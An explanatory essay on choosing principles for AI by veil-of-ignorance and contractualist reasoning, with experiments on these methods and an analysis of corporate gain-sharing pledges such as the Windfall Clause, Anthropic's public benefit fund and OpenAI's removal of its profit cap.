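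One way to choose principles for an AI is to look for an *overlapping consensus*, a set of principles that people accept for different reasons. For example, some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, and others because they think rights promote welfare. But the most widely accepted rights mainly forbid harm and don't specify which goals an AI should pursue. Rights such as healthcare would give it more guidance but have less support. Agreement can also be superficial. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but disagreed substantially about what those principles meant.

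Gabriel expects that people behind a veil of ignorance, who didn't know their own position or beliefs, would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would want opportunities for human control and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. In its strongest form, this last principle would require an AI to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned. He also expects people to choose different principles for a personal assistant than for an AI that helps run public services.

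The remaining option is *social choice*, which combines people's actual views by a formula or a vote. Kenneth Arrow and later theorists proved that no method of combining individual rankings can meet even a set of very mild conditions. But voting has the advantage over the veil that people have actually endorsed the result, which Gabriel thinks can make it binding in a way it otherwise wouldn't be. The methods can also be combined, for instance by having citizens vote on principles that a panel chose behind a veil.

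### The harvesting experiments

Gabriel later helped test the veil on real people. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies and analysed responses from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees in separate fields, some dense and some sparse. An AI assistant could follow one of two principles, either collecting as many trees as possible, which meant working mainly in the dense fields, or helping the players who started out worst off. The researchers assigned the fields at random and told participants they would earn a bonus for every tree from their own field. Some participants chose the AI's principle before learning which field was theirs, and others afterwards. The other three players were bots, although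 the researchers presented them as people in every study but one.

The table gives the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2.6, for example, would raise a share of 50% to 72%.

| Study | People recruited | What was different | Veil's effect on choosing to help the worst-off | Veil's effect on repeating a choice that no longer paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 | 8.6 |
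| 2 | 890 | Larger sample | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 891 | Players harvested trees in a real-time game | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 | No clear effect |
| 5 | 235 | Principles had only the labels A and B | No clear effect | No clear effect |

In a chart published by Gabriel and McKee, almost 75% of people behind the veil, who didn't know their own position, chose to help the worst-off. The chart's description is inconsistent about those who knew their position. It gives their share as almost 25%, but also describes their bar as about half as tall, which would mean roughly 37%. The effects were much smaller in studies 2 and 3, which are probably a better guide than study 1 because they had far more participants. Gabriel and McKee describe the pattern as consistent across all five versions, but the effect in study 5 was not statistically significant. People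 may need to read an explanation of a principle before the veil makes much difference to their choice.

Harsanyi's argument implies that someone behind the veil who wanted only the largest expected bonus should have told the AI to collect as many trees as possible, but most participants behind the veil didn't. The bonus was at most £1.50, so they can't have been protecting themselves against disaster, and their general attitudes to risk explained only 6.5% of the variation in choices in study 1. Politics explained 2.5% on a liberal-conservative scale and 1% on a left-right scale.

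Whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation. This doesn't prove that concern for fairness caused the choice, because participants wrote their explanations afterward, and someone who has just helped the worst-off will naturally describe the decision as fair. In four of the five studies, people behind the veil mentioned fairness significantly more often than people who knew their position, which is better evidence.

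### Whether the choices lasted

After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. They were most interested in people who had benefited from their first choice but would now lose by repeating it.

In study 2, 66% of such people who had chosen to help the worst-off stood by that choice if they had made it from behind the veil, compared with 30% if they had known their field. Among those who had chosen to maximise the harvest, the figures were 29% and 33%. The veil therefore made people more likely to stand by a choice to help the worst-off, but not a choice to maximise the harvest.

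Some of this difference probably reflects who chose each principle. Many people who knew they had a sparse field would have chosen to help the worst-off because it benefited them, so they had an obvious reason to switch once they got a dense one. People behind the veil hadn't known which principle would benefit them. The extra round was also hypothetical, so people lost nothing by keeping their original choice.

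The harvesting game differs greatly from a contest over an AI's values. Nobody in it owned the AI, and one participant decided for the whole group without bargaining. The veil hid only which field a player had, not the player's moral or religious views, which are what rival value-setters disagree about. Weidinger and colleagues call for tests in other cultures and with more principles, including ones that guarantee a minimum.

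### When a guaranteed minimum is an option

An older experiment did include that option. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked 34 groups of five students to agree on a principle for distributing income, without knowing which income class they would end up in. The principle would determine their real payments. They could maximise the lowest income, the average income, the average with a guaranteed minimum, or the average with a limit on inequality. If a group couldn't agree unanimously, a random draw set its payments.

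In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They also varied the language models and the language of the agents' instructions.

| Groups | Highest minimum | Highest average | Average with a guaranteed minimum | Average with a limit on inequality | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
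| Students | 1 | 1 | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| AI agents, main test | 0 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 3 |
| Chinese models | 14 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| US models | 4 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Instructions in English | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Instructions in Mandarin | 1 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 6 |
| Instructions in Spanish | 0 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 15 |

Only one group of students chose maximin, the principle that Rawls's argument favours, and only one chose Harsanyi's. Most wanted a minimum for everyone and as much as possible beyond it. Weidinger and colleagues' participants might have chosen the same if they had been offered that option, so their results are stronger evidence that the veil draws attention to the worst-off than that people accept maximin.

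The AI agents favoured the same principle as the students, but they were not reliable stand-ins for them. Groups using Chinese models chose the highest minimum more than three times as often as groups using US models. Agents with Spanish instructions failed to agree in 15 of 34 groups, compared with 4 for English. A developer who used such agents to find out what people would choose without knowing their own position could get a different answer just by changing the model or translating the instructions.

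### Asking an AI what everyone would accept

According to contractualism, people with different values can decide what to do by asking what they would agree to under fair conditions. An AI could simulate that agreement. Suppose a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but all the neighbours have agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve. An AI that only followed the rule would object to the party, while one that considered what the affected people would accept would allow it.

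Simulating an agreement requires some view of what a fair compromise is. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared multiplying everyone's gains (Nash's product) with adding them. They asked US adults to choose the best compromise among three health policies affecting three equally large groups. One policy might save two groups $101 per medical visit and the third group $1, while another saves each group $51. The first has the larger sum, 203 against 153, but the second has the larger product, about 133,000 against 10,000.

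When Nash's product and the sum led to different policies and participants saw only the numbers, 116 of 216 answers matched the product and 37 matched the sum. With charts, between 145 and 165 matched the product. Participants also preferred the product's policy to the one that did best for the worst-off group when the two differed.

Participants found the numbers hard to judge without charts. Even when Nash's product and the sum favoured the same policy, only 56 of 132 answers matched it, and guessing would have produced 44. The participants were also outsiders comparing invented groups, so they lost nothing by recommending a compromise. When the two methods favoured different policies, GPT-4 chose the one with the higher product even more often than people did. But when both methods favoured the same policy, GPT-4 often did no better than chance in the main set of cases, so it wasn't consistently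 reasoning as the participants did.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, turn simulated agreement into a proposal for AI. Working out the ideal bargain for every decision would take too much time and information, so an AI should use cheaper methods when they are good enough. It might follow an existing rule, ask what would happen if everybody acted in the same way, or simulate negotiations in detail. In Levine and colleagues' formula, the AI chooses the method with the highest value of

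expected product of everyone's gains − cost of using the method.

Suppose following a rule would give two people gains of 2 each, for a product of 4. Simulating their negotiation would find a plan with gains of 3 each, for a product of 9, but the simulation carries a penalty of 3. It is still worthwhile, because 9 − 3 is more than 4. But if one person's utilities were on a scale a tenth as large, the products would be 0.4 and 0.9, and the simulation would no longer be worthwhile. Nash's own rule doesn't depend on the scale of anyone's utility. Subtracting a penalty from the product loses that advantage, so someone has to choose a common scale.

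Levine and colleagues tested the idea on 240 dilemmas that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner can't be reached. In the easy half, following the rule was right. In the hard half, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person it protected. Models told to follow rules used little computation but did badly on the hard cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both kinds but used the most computation. Models told to choose between the methods themselves had results in between, with high accuracy on easy cases and less computation than simulating a negotiation every time. These instructions helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

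This shows that a model can follow instructions to reason in these ways, but not that it can find fair agreements between real opponents. Levine and colleagues wrote the correct answers themselves, using the contractualist ideal, so a model told to look for mutual benefit had an advantage. Their hard cases also had a solution that helped everyone, and there may be no such solution for rivals competing to control an AI.

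Simulated bargaining can also bring back the inequalities of power that a veil would hide, because it measures each party's gain against what that party would have without a deal. In the first table, Nash's product is highest under the guaranteed minimum if every group would get nothing without a deal. If group 1 could secure 75 on its own, the product would instead be highest under maximising the total, which leaves group 4 with 4. In that case, an AI that correctly predicted what these groups would accept would recommend the rule that is worst for the weakest group.

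### Does a hypothetical agreement bind anyone?

A company that knows it leads in AI could admit that it would have agreed to protect the worst-off if it hadn't known its position, and still see no reason to give anything up now. Similarly, a homeowner who would have bought flood insurance doesn't owe a premium after a dry year if nobody sold her a policy. A simulated bargain is also an agreement the company never made, and the company may control the model that runs the simulation.

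A hypothetical agreement can still be a useful test of fairness. If a company rejects a rule only because it now knows the rule will cost it money, its employees, customers and government can see that its objection is self-interested and may put pressure on it. This works best when everyone agrees on what people behind the veil would choose. Without that agreement, a leader in group 1's position could cite Harsanyi in good faith and keep its 100 units, while group 4 cited Rawls.

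The veil is also more practical when people really don't know their future position. A legislature could set rules for AI before anyone knows which companies or regions will gain most from it. Legislators wouldn't have to pretend not to know, and their decision would be law.

### Rivals who don't know who will win

Great powers may be in a similar position. Forethought describes rivals as making deals "behind the veil of ignorance" when neither knows which of them would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Even without any special concern for fairness, each can want protection for the loser because it might be the loser, and the rivals sign an actual agreement.

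This veil is only partial, though, because each side still knows its own identity and has some idea of its chances. A strong favourite will demand more than half, and a side with linear values won't accept a smaller expected share to reduce its risk. Harsanyi's choosers would ignore such differences in power and give every position the same weight.

People outside the race may get nothing from a deal made this way. Suppose two powers with even odds of winning can split 10,000 units between themselves, except for 1 unit left to the rest of the world, or give the rest of the world an equal third. With logarithmic utility, each power gets 3.70 from the first plan and 3.52 from the second, so both prefer the first. Someone equally likely to be in any of the three positions would expect only 2.47 from the first plan and would choose the second. The powers' uncertainty about which of them will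 win doesn't help countries that already know they have no chance of winning.

Uncertainty about their own future values might give two competing powers a reason to protect values that neither holds now. Uncertainty about who will win does not. Forethought notes that each side may be unsure how its values will change, particularly if its leaders don't fully understand the advice they get from AI. For example, a government that might later care about animals has some reason to leave room for that now. The reason is weak if today's leaders want to prevent such a change.

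The partial veil also lifts as soon as one side pulls ahead, and that side may then want to break the deal. In the harvesting game in study 2, about a third of the people who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off changed their minds once that choice would no longer help them, even though they had only a hypothetical bonus to gain.

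## What have AI companies promised to share?

A company that doesn't yet know whether it will win the AI race can promise to share what it would earn if it wins. This gain-sharing pledge costs little if the company loses, so it is easiest to make while losing is still a real possibility. The most detailed design for such a pledge dates from 2020. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, promised part of its own shares.

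### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a contract in which a company binds itself to give away part of its profits if they become historically large. The contract would compare the company's pre-tax profits with the world's economic output in the same year, because a sum that looks enormous now might be ordinary in a much richer world.

The rates work like income tax bands, and O'Keefe and colleagues offered them only as an illustration. The dollar amounts below use the IMF's projection of $126.3 trillion for world output in 2026 (*Statistical Appendix*, 2026).

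| Part of the year's profit, as a share of world output | In 2026 dollars | Share the company gives away |
|---|---|---|
| First 0.1% | Up to $126 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.6 trillion | 50% |

Each rate applies only to the profit inside its band. If a company's profit *P* is between 1% and 10% of world output *W*, it owes

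0.01 × 0.009*W* + 0.2 × (*P* − 0.01*W*).

Suppose a company makes a profit equal to 2% of this year's world output, or about $2.53 trillion. It gives away nothing from the first $126 billion, $11 billion from the next $1.14 trillion and $253 billion from the rest. The total is $264 billion, about 10% of its profit. A company with a profit equal to 10% of world output would give away about 18% of that profit.

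The higher rates apply only to the profit above each threshold, so a company always keeps more by earning more and has no reason to hold its profits just below a threshold. A company that has made a few small payments in the 1% band will find it harder to argue later that it never meant to keep the promise, and whoever distributes the money gets some practice while the sums are modest.

### What today's companies would owe

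O'Keefe and colleagues compared their thresholds with real profits and found that only the oil company Saudi Aramco was above the first one. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06% of world output.

At least two companies at the centre of the AI boom have since passed 0.1%. Nvidia, which makes most of its money from data centre chips, reported operating income of $63.7 billion and $77.5 billion in its last two quarters, so it earned more than $126 billion in six months. At the latest quarter's pace, it would earn $310 billion in a year. If Nvidia had signed the Clause, it would owe about $1.8 billion on that profit, or 0.6%.

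Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a net profit of $200.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Infobae's *Alphabet (Google) reduce un 25% el beneficio en el tercer trimestre* (2026). That figure is after tax, but the Clause counts profit before tax, so Alphabet would owe at least $750 million for the year unless it loses money in the last quarter.

Profits on this scale can depend on share prices as well as sales. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports that Alphabet's operating income rose 30% in the third quarter while its net profit fell 24%, mainly because it lost $8.7 billion on its investments after gaining $10.7 billion a year earlier. The illustrative Clause counts all of a company's profits, so swings like this would change what Alphabet owed even if its own business had not changed.

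Anthropic would owe nothing, since it had an operating loss of $567 million on third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Even if all its revenue were profit, a year at that pace would bring in $68 billion, little more than half of the first threshold.

The Clause would therefore raise very little money today. Nvidia would have to earn about four times as much before any of its profit reached the 20% band.

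### What it costs to sign

The low cost is part of the design. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in a shorter paper also called *The Windfall Clause*, imagined a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. It would then owe $488 billion every year. After discounting future payments at 10% a year, they put the expected cost of signing at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. (Discounting at exactly 10% from 2060 back to 2019 gives closer to $1 billion.)

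A large technology company could afford either sum, but only because the windfall is so unlikely. A company that gave itself a 20% chance of the same profits would face 20 times the cost, or about $13 billion by O'Keefe and colleagues' method. The expected cost of signing is therefore highest for the companies most likely to earn a windfall.

In return, a company might gain goodwill, attract researchers who want to work for a responsible employer, and face less hostility from governments. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. Reputation may not explain the whole gap, since the firms may differ in other ways. But even a much smaller saving could matter in AI, where top researchers are scarce and expensive.

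### Would competing companies join?

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack looked for a stronger reason for firms to sign the Clause. They added it to a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which firms race to build an AI powerful enough to transform society.

Each firm in the model has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, which is the probability of avoiding disaster if that firm wins. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. *Enmity* measures how much a firm dislikes losing to a rival. At an enmity of 0.5, a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster, so losing to a perfectly safe rival is worth 0.5.

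Suppose there are two firms with an enmity of 0.5, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.25. If the leader chose a safety of 1, the other firm could win by choosing a safety just under 0.75. That would be worth almost 0.75 to it, and losing would be worth only 0.5. The leader has to lower its own safety until its rival no longer gains by undercutting it. That happens when safety equals

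the leader's advantage ÷ enmity,

which is 0.25 ÷ 0.5, or 0.5. The race then ends in disaster half the time. The leader can expect 0.5 and its rival 0.25.

Now suppose both firms have promised to give away 62.5% of the prize if they win, and each values a donated dollar at 60% of a dollar it keeps. The gap between winning and losing is now much smaller, because most of the prize goes to the same causes either way. The rival has less reason to cut corners on safety, so the leader can choose a safety of 1 and still win. The leader's expected payoff rises to 0.75 and its rival's to about 0.56. The winner does better despite giving away most of the prize, because without the promise half of all races would leave no prize.

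A firm might prefer to let its competitors sign while it stays out. Bova and colleagues prevent this by having the Clause take effect only if every competitor signs. Each firm then compares a race in which everyone has signed with one in which nobody has.

Their main finding is that firms join more often when the competition is more dangerous. In the basic case, two firms with an enmity of 0.5 don't yet know who will lead. The paper's formulas give a 23% risk of disaster without the Clause, and both firms would pledge the entire prize if they valued a donated dollar at 58 cents or more. With five firms, the risk rises to 45% and the threshold falls to 33 cents. A firm would then sign even if it valued the charities less than a rival's win.

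Greater enmity and closer capabilities have a similar effect. In each case the firms expect to gain less from racing without a deal, so they will give up more to make the race safe.

Bova and colleagues found that firms would rarely want to leave once they find out who is ahead, although the leader would often like to negotiate a smaller pledge. The exception is a leader whose advantage is at least as large as its enmity. It can already win while being completely safe, so the Clause takes away part of its prize and gives it nothing in return. A strong favourite in a bargain over resources poses the same difficulty, and a company with that large a lead is the one whose promise would matter most to everyone else.

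The result also depends on the convenient assumptions that there is a single winner, all firms feel the same enmity, and they all expect the winner to pay. Requiring every competitor to sign removes the temptation to stay out, but it also means one refusal cancels the deal for everyone. If four companies signed and a fifth, backed by its government, preferred to keep its winnings, the other four would be back in the original race.

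### Anthropic's promise of shares

O'Keefe and colleagues also suggested several variations on their formula. One would cap each investor's earnings, as OpenAI once did. Another would have the company give a non-profit a set number of shares when the company's profits or market value pass some level. Anthropic's plan resembles the second.

On 18 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. Sultan and Shah reported in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the fund would be a company wholly owned by Anthropic. The fund could receive another 2% of the shares for every 50% increase in Anthropic's value, but the board would decide each time whether to add them.

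Anthropic said the fund might donate to non-profits, pay specific groups of people or help workers affected by AI. It had not yet said who would be eligible or when payments would start, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. It also had not said what starting value it would use, how it would calculate the increases or whether the fund's stake would be capped.

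These details could matter more than the initial 5%. Suppose the starting value is $1.3 trillion and Anthropic eventually becomes ten times as valuable. If each step requires a 50% rise over the previous step, the company passes five steps and the fund could hold 15% of the shares. If each step instead requires a rise equal to half the starting value, the company passes 18 steps and the fund could hold 41%. If the board adds nothing, the fund keeps its 5%.

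Anthropic sold shares at an offer price of $83 before trading began on 19 November. They opened at $111.50, reached $115 during the day and closed at $97.17. If the offer price were the starting point, the first extra 2% would become possible at $124.50. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* values Anthropic at about $1.3 trillion at the close, or $1.8 trillion including shares it may still have to issue. At those values, 5% is worth between $65 billion and $90 billion.

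According to The Tech Portal, the listing also showed that Anthropic's seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes, so they could approve the plan without anyone else's support if an ordinary majority is enough. A separate trust elects four of the seven directors, and the directors would decide on any later shares.

Anthropic's founders have made a larger promise of their own, pledging to donate 80% of their wealth, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts their combined stake at about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so 80% of it would be nearly $120 billion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that they also sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, which would have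 brought them at least $1.9 billion.

Anthropic also matches shares that its employees pledge to give away, and about half of its employees take part. It says all these commitments together cover roughly 20% of its shares. The new fund would account for 5 percentage points and the founders' pledges for about 8, so the employees' pledges and the company's match presumably make up most of the rest.

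### How the promises compare

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, which would hold investments on the public's behalf. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has promised shares for children. If children held the shares themselves, they would own part of a company and wouldn't depend on a fund to decide what to pay them.

The table covers the Clause, Anthropic's commitments and OpenAI's proposal.

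| Promise | What triggers payment | How much | Who receives it | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Yearly profit above 0.1% of world output | 1% to 50% of the profit in each band | Good causes, preferably worldwide | The contract, if a company signs one |
| Anthropic's fund, first shares | Stockholder approval | 5% of the company's shares | Possibly non-profits, workers or other groups | Depends on the stockholders' vote |
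| Anthropic's fund, later shares | Each 50% rise in the company's value | Up to 2% of the shares each time | The same fund | Nothing, since the board may decline |
| Founders' pledges | The founders making their donations | 80% of their wealth | Causes they donate to | A personal promise |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | A government creating the fund | Depends on how the government finances it | The public | Nothing, since it is only a proposal |

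The Clause and Anthropic's fund would pay out at very different levels of profit. A 5% shareholder receives 5% of any dividend, however small the company's profit. The Clause takes nothing from ordinary profits but requires more than 5% once a company's profits exceed about 1.3% of world output, or $1.6 trillion this year. Anthropic's fund could therefore be useful much sooner, though the Clause would provide more money in the extreme case that motivated it.

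A company can also give shares when it is profitable but short of cash. Infobae reports that Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more on its operations and investments in the third quarter than its operations brought in. Owing cash under the Clause at such a time would be awkward. Giving away newly issued shares takes no cash, because existing shareholders bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company.

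### The arguments for and against

The main argument for voluntary pledges is that a single company can make one now, without the political majority that new taxes need. A pledge can also help people in countries that have no AI industry to tax. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the Clause as a middle way that would work alongside taxation, in case taxes fail to capture enough of an AI monopoly's profits. It adds that sharing profits would compensate people for the labour and creativity that AI systems learn from.

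Critics reply that elected governments should tax such profits and decide how to spend them. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, and they suggest that a contract could reduce a company's payments if its taxes became very high. But they also say that signing benefits companies because governments may be less inclined to tax or seize a firm that has signed. This gives critics a reason for suspicion, since Nvidia's payment of $1.8 billion would save it money if it prevented a tax increase of even 1% of its profits, which would cost $3.1 billion.

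Companies might also avoid paying. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that they could use creative accounting, move profits into related companies, or spend unnecessarily to keep profits low. Ordinary spending could also keep profits low. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. A company that kept spending its income this way could become extremely powerful while owing little or nothing under a formula based on profit.

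Critics object that the rates are too low or too high. A company earning a tenth of the world's output would still keep 82% of its profit before tax, which seems generous if its AI has put millions of people out of work. Higher rates would leave less to invest and could slow the growth that the pledge is supposed to share. This second objection is weak at the illustrative rates, because the 20% rate applies only to profits beyond any that O'Keefe and colleagues could find in history.

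The sums may also look smaller to the people receiving them. Divided equally among the world's 8 billion people, Anthropic's 5% would be a single payment of about $8 to $11 each, and the $264 billion a year from a company earning 2% of world output would be $33 each a year. Either sum could do much more good if it went only to the poorest people or to workers who had lost their jobs.

A pledge by one company is also poor insurance against the effects of AI as a whole. If a rival overtakes Anthropic and the rival's AI displaces millions of workers, Anthropic's shares could lose most of their value just when those workers need help. A public fund that invested in many companies would be safer. The Clause could also work, but only if the winning company had signed it.

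### Why control stays where it is

None of these promises gives anyone outside the company a say over what its AI does. Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote its founders, and giving 5% of the shares to a fund that Anthropic owns would not change that.

Sharing money can still affect power indirectly. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a few very rich shareholders could gain lasting influence over culture and politics, and giving away some of their wealth would reduce that influence. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political contributions. This stops the company from using the fund to gain political influence, but it also means the shares can't pay for a campaign to regulate Anthropic.

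Leaving control out also weakens the case that pledges make a race safer. Bova and colleagues assume that the winner can divide the whole prize, whether it consists of profits, market share or economic power. Suppose that half of the prize's value in the earlier example comes from deciding what the AI pursues, and the winner keeps that half. Even if both firms promised to give away all the money, the leader could raise its safety only to 0.8. The risk of disaster would fall from 50% to 20% instead of disappearing.

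The value of a pledge to someone who loses the race therefore depends on what they wanted from winning. A large enough payment could mostly satisfy someone who mainly wants a secure and comfortable life, but not someone who wants the AI to protect animals or respect a religious law.

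## What could hold the parties to a deal?

Two rivals can agree to share while neither knows who will win, but if one later pulls far enough ahead to take everything, it has a strong reason to break the deal. This is the *commitment problem*, in which a promise that both sides gain from making may no longer benefit the side that has to keep it. The other side can foresee this, so it may refuse to give up anything in return for the promise.

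Suppose the two powers in Forethought's model have agreed to take 5,000 units each, and one later gets a chance to seize all 10,000. If the attempt fails, it will be left with 1 unit. With logarithmic utility, it should try only if its chance of success is above about 92%, while with linear utility the threshold is 50%. If a failed attempt still left it with its 5,000 units, it should try under either utility function, however small its chance. Enforcement therefore has to make a breach less likely to succeed or make the violator lose more if it fails.

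Enforcement doesn't have to be fully reliable because, as Forethought points out, parties can accept some risk that an attractive deal will fail. Suppose a power has logarithmic utility, intends to keep its word, and would be left with 1 unit if its rival broke the deal. It would still prefer an even split to an even race as long as the risk of betrayal was below about 46%. A power with linear utility would accept no risk, because it values the split no more than the race.

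### Could a court enforce a company's pledge?

A company's directors must act in its best interests, so shareholders might sue them for promising to give away its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that their Windfall Clause would survive such a challenge in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Under the *business judgment rule*, Delaware courts mostly defer to directors' decisions, including donations that bring the company only goodwill.

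The courts also expect donations to be reasonable, and their guide is the federal tax deduction, which is capped at 10% of a company's taxable income. At the Clause's illustrative rates, a company would owe more than 10% of its profit once that profit passed about 1.9% of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should look at the expected cost on the day the company signs. They compare the Clause to share options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, a year when the company was worth $100 million, and he later made over $5.3 billion from them before tax. No board could have justified paying him that sum in 2005, but the options were reasonable because such success was unlikely.

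This defence gets weaker as a company's chance of a windfall rises, because the company's expected cost rises too. O'Keefe and colleagues also concede that judges might depart from precedent when faced with such an unusual contract.

If a company signed and later refused to pay, the *distributor* could sue it. The distributor is the other party to the contract and would receive and spend the money. American courts often enforce promises to charities even if the charity gave nothing in return. California and New York also require that somebody acted on the promise, but setting up the distributor would probably meet that requirement. The intended beneficiaries would have no contract with the company. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that individuals could have a right to challenge how the distributor manages the money, but this would not help them if the company never paid.

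Shareholders who wanted to stop the payments would normally have to sue within three years of the signing. In one Delaware case, shareholders sued in 1990 over a 1986 contract to hire seven ships. They argued that carrying out the contract was a continuing wrong, but the court disagreed. Delaware courts are also reluctant to cancel the rights of an innocent party to a contract. When shareholders of the energy company El Paso challenged its sale to Kinder Morgan, the judge thought they would probably win but refused to rewrite the terms, because Kinder Morgan had never agreed to the new ones.

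A company would also struggle to avoid payment by moving its money or its AI elsewhere. It couldn't lawfully pay out all its money as dividends first, because it can pay dividends only from what remains after its debts. Selling its AI to a company that hadn't signed wouldn't help much either, since the sale price would count as profit.

All this assumes that courts still have power over the company. Any company that owed large sums under the Clause would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it could bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest that the company pay the distributor's legal fees and give the distributor access to any AI that would be an advantage in court, but a company willing to bribe a judge might not hand over its best AI.

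The distributor might also release the company from its commitment, because the parties to a contract can usually agree to change it. Anthropic would own its planned fund, so the fund is unlikely to sue Anthropic. OpenAI has already changed the terms of a similar arrangement.

### How OpenAI removed its profit cap

When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in March 2019, it limited what investors could earn. *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) announced that first-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and that anything beyond that would belong to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2021 that the cap was by then a single-digit multiple.

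In the announcement, OpenAI described its commitment to its mission as legal and personal. When discussing its structure, however, OpenAI said it "may update our implementation as the world changes".

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control but that it would remove the cap. In a letter published in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025), Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not when there were many strong competitors. He also wrote that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars to make its services widely available, and might eventually need trillions.

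The change took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit received 26% of the company's shares, worth about $130 billion, in place of its claim to everything above the caps. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit also received a warrant that will give it more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

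Taylor's *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) announced that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, plans to spend an initial $25 billion on health and on protection against AI risks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025.

### Who could object

The nonprofit's board could have refused the exchange, but it approved the terms unanimously. All but one of its directors also sit on the company's board, so nearly the same people were responsible for both sides of the bargain. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* argues that four of the eight directors plausibly don't count as independent, though the company has decided that they do.

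Microsoft had its own contractual rights to bargain with. It gave up being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 at the latest and secured OpenAI's commitment to buy another $250 billion of cloud services.

The public had no contract with OpenAI, but Delaware's attorney general, an elected state official, represented the public in the negotiation. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit. OpenAI's mission is to benefit everyone, so the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes those people as "all of humanity".

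In 2024 Elon Musk, a co-founder who had donated $38 million, sued to enforce OpenAI's original purpose. He asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and redirect $150 billion to a charitable trust. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports that his lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The jury didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken any duty to remain a nonprofit (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal.

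Time limits can therefore strengthen or weaken a pledge. Delaware's three-year limit would protect a Windfall Clause from shareholders who changed their minds, but a donor's attempt to hold OpenAI to its original purpose failed because of a similar limit.

### What the attorneys general obtained

Both attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for commitments that mostly concerned control of the company. Neither restored the cap. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit also keeps a safety committee that can stop a model's release, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

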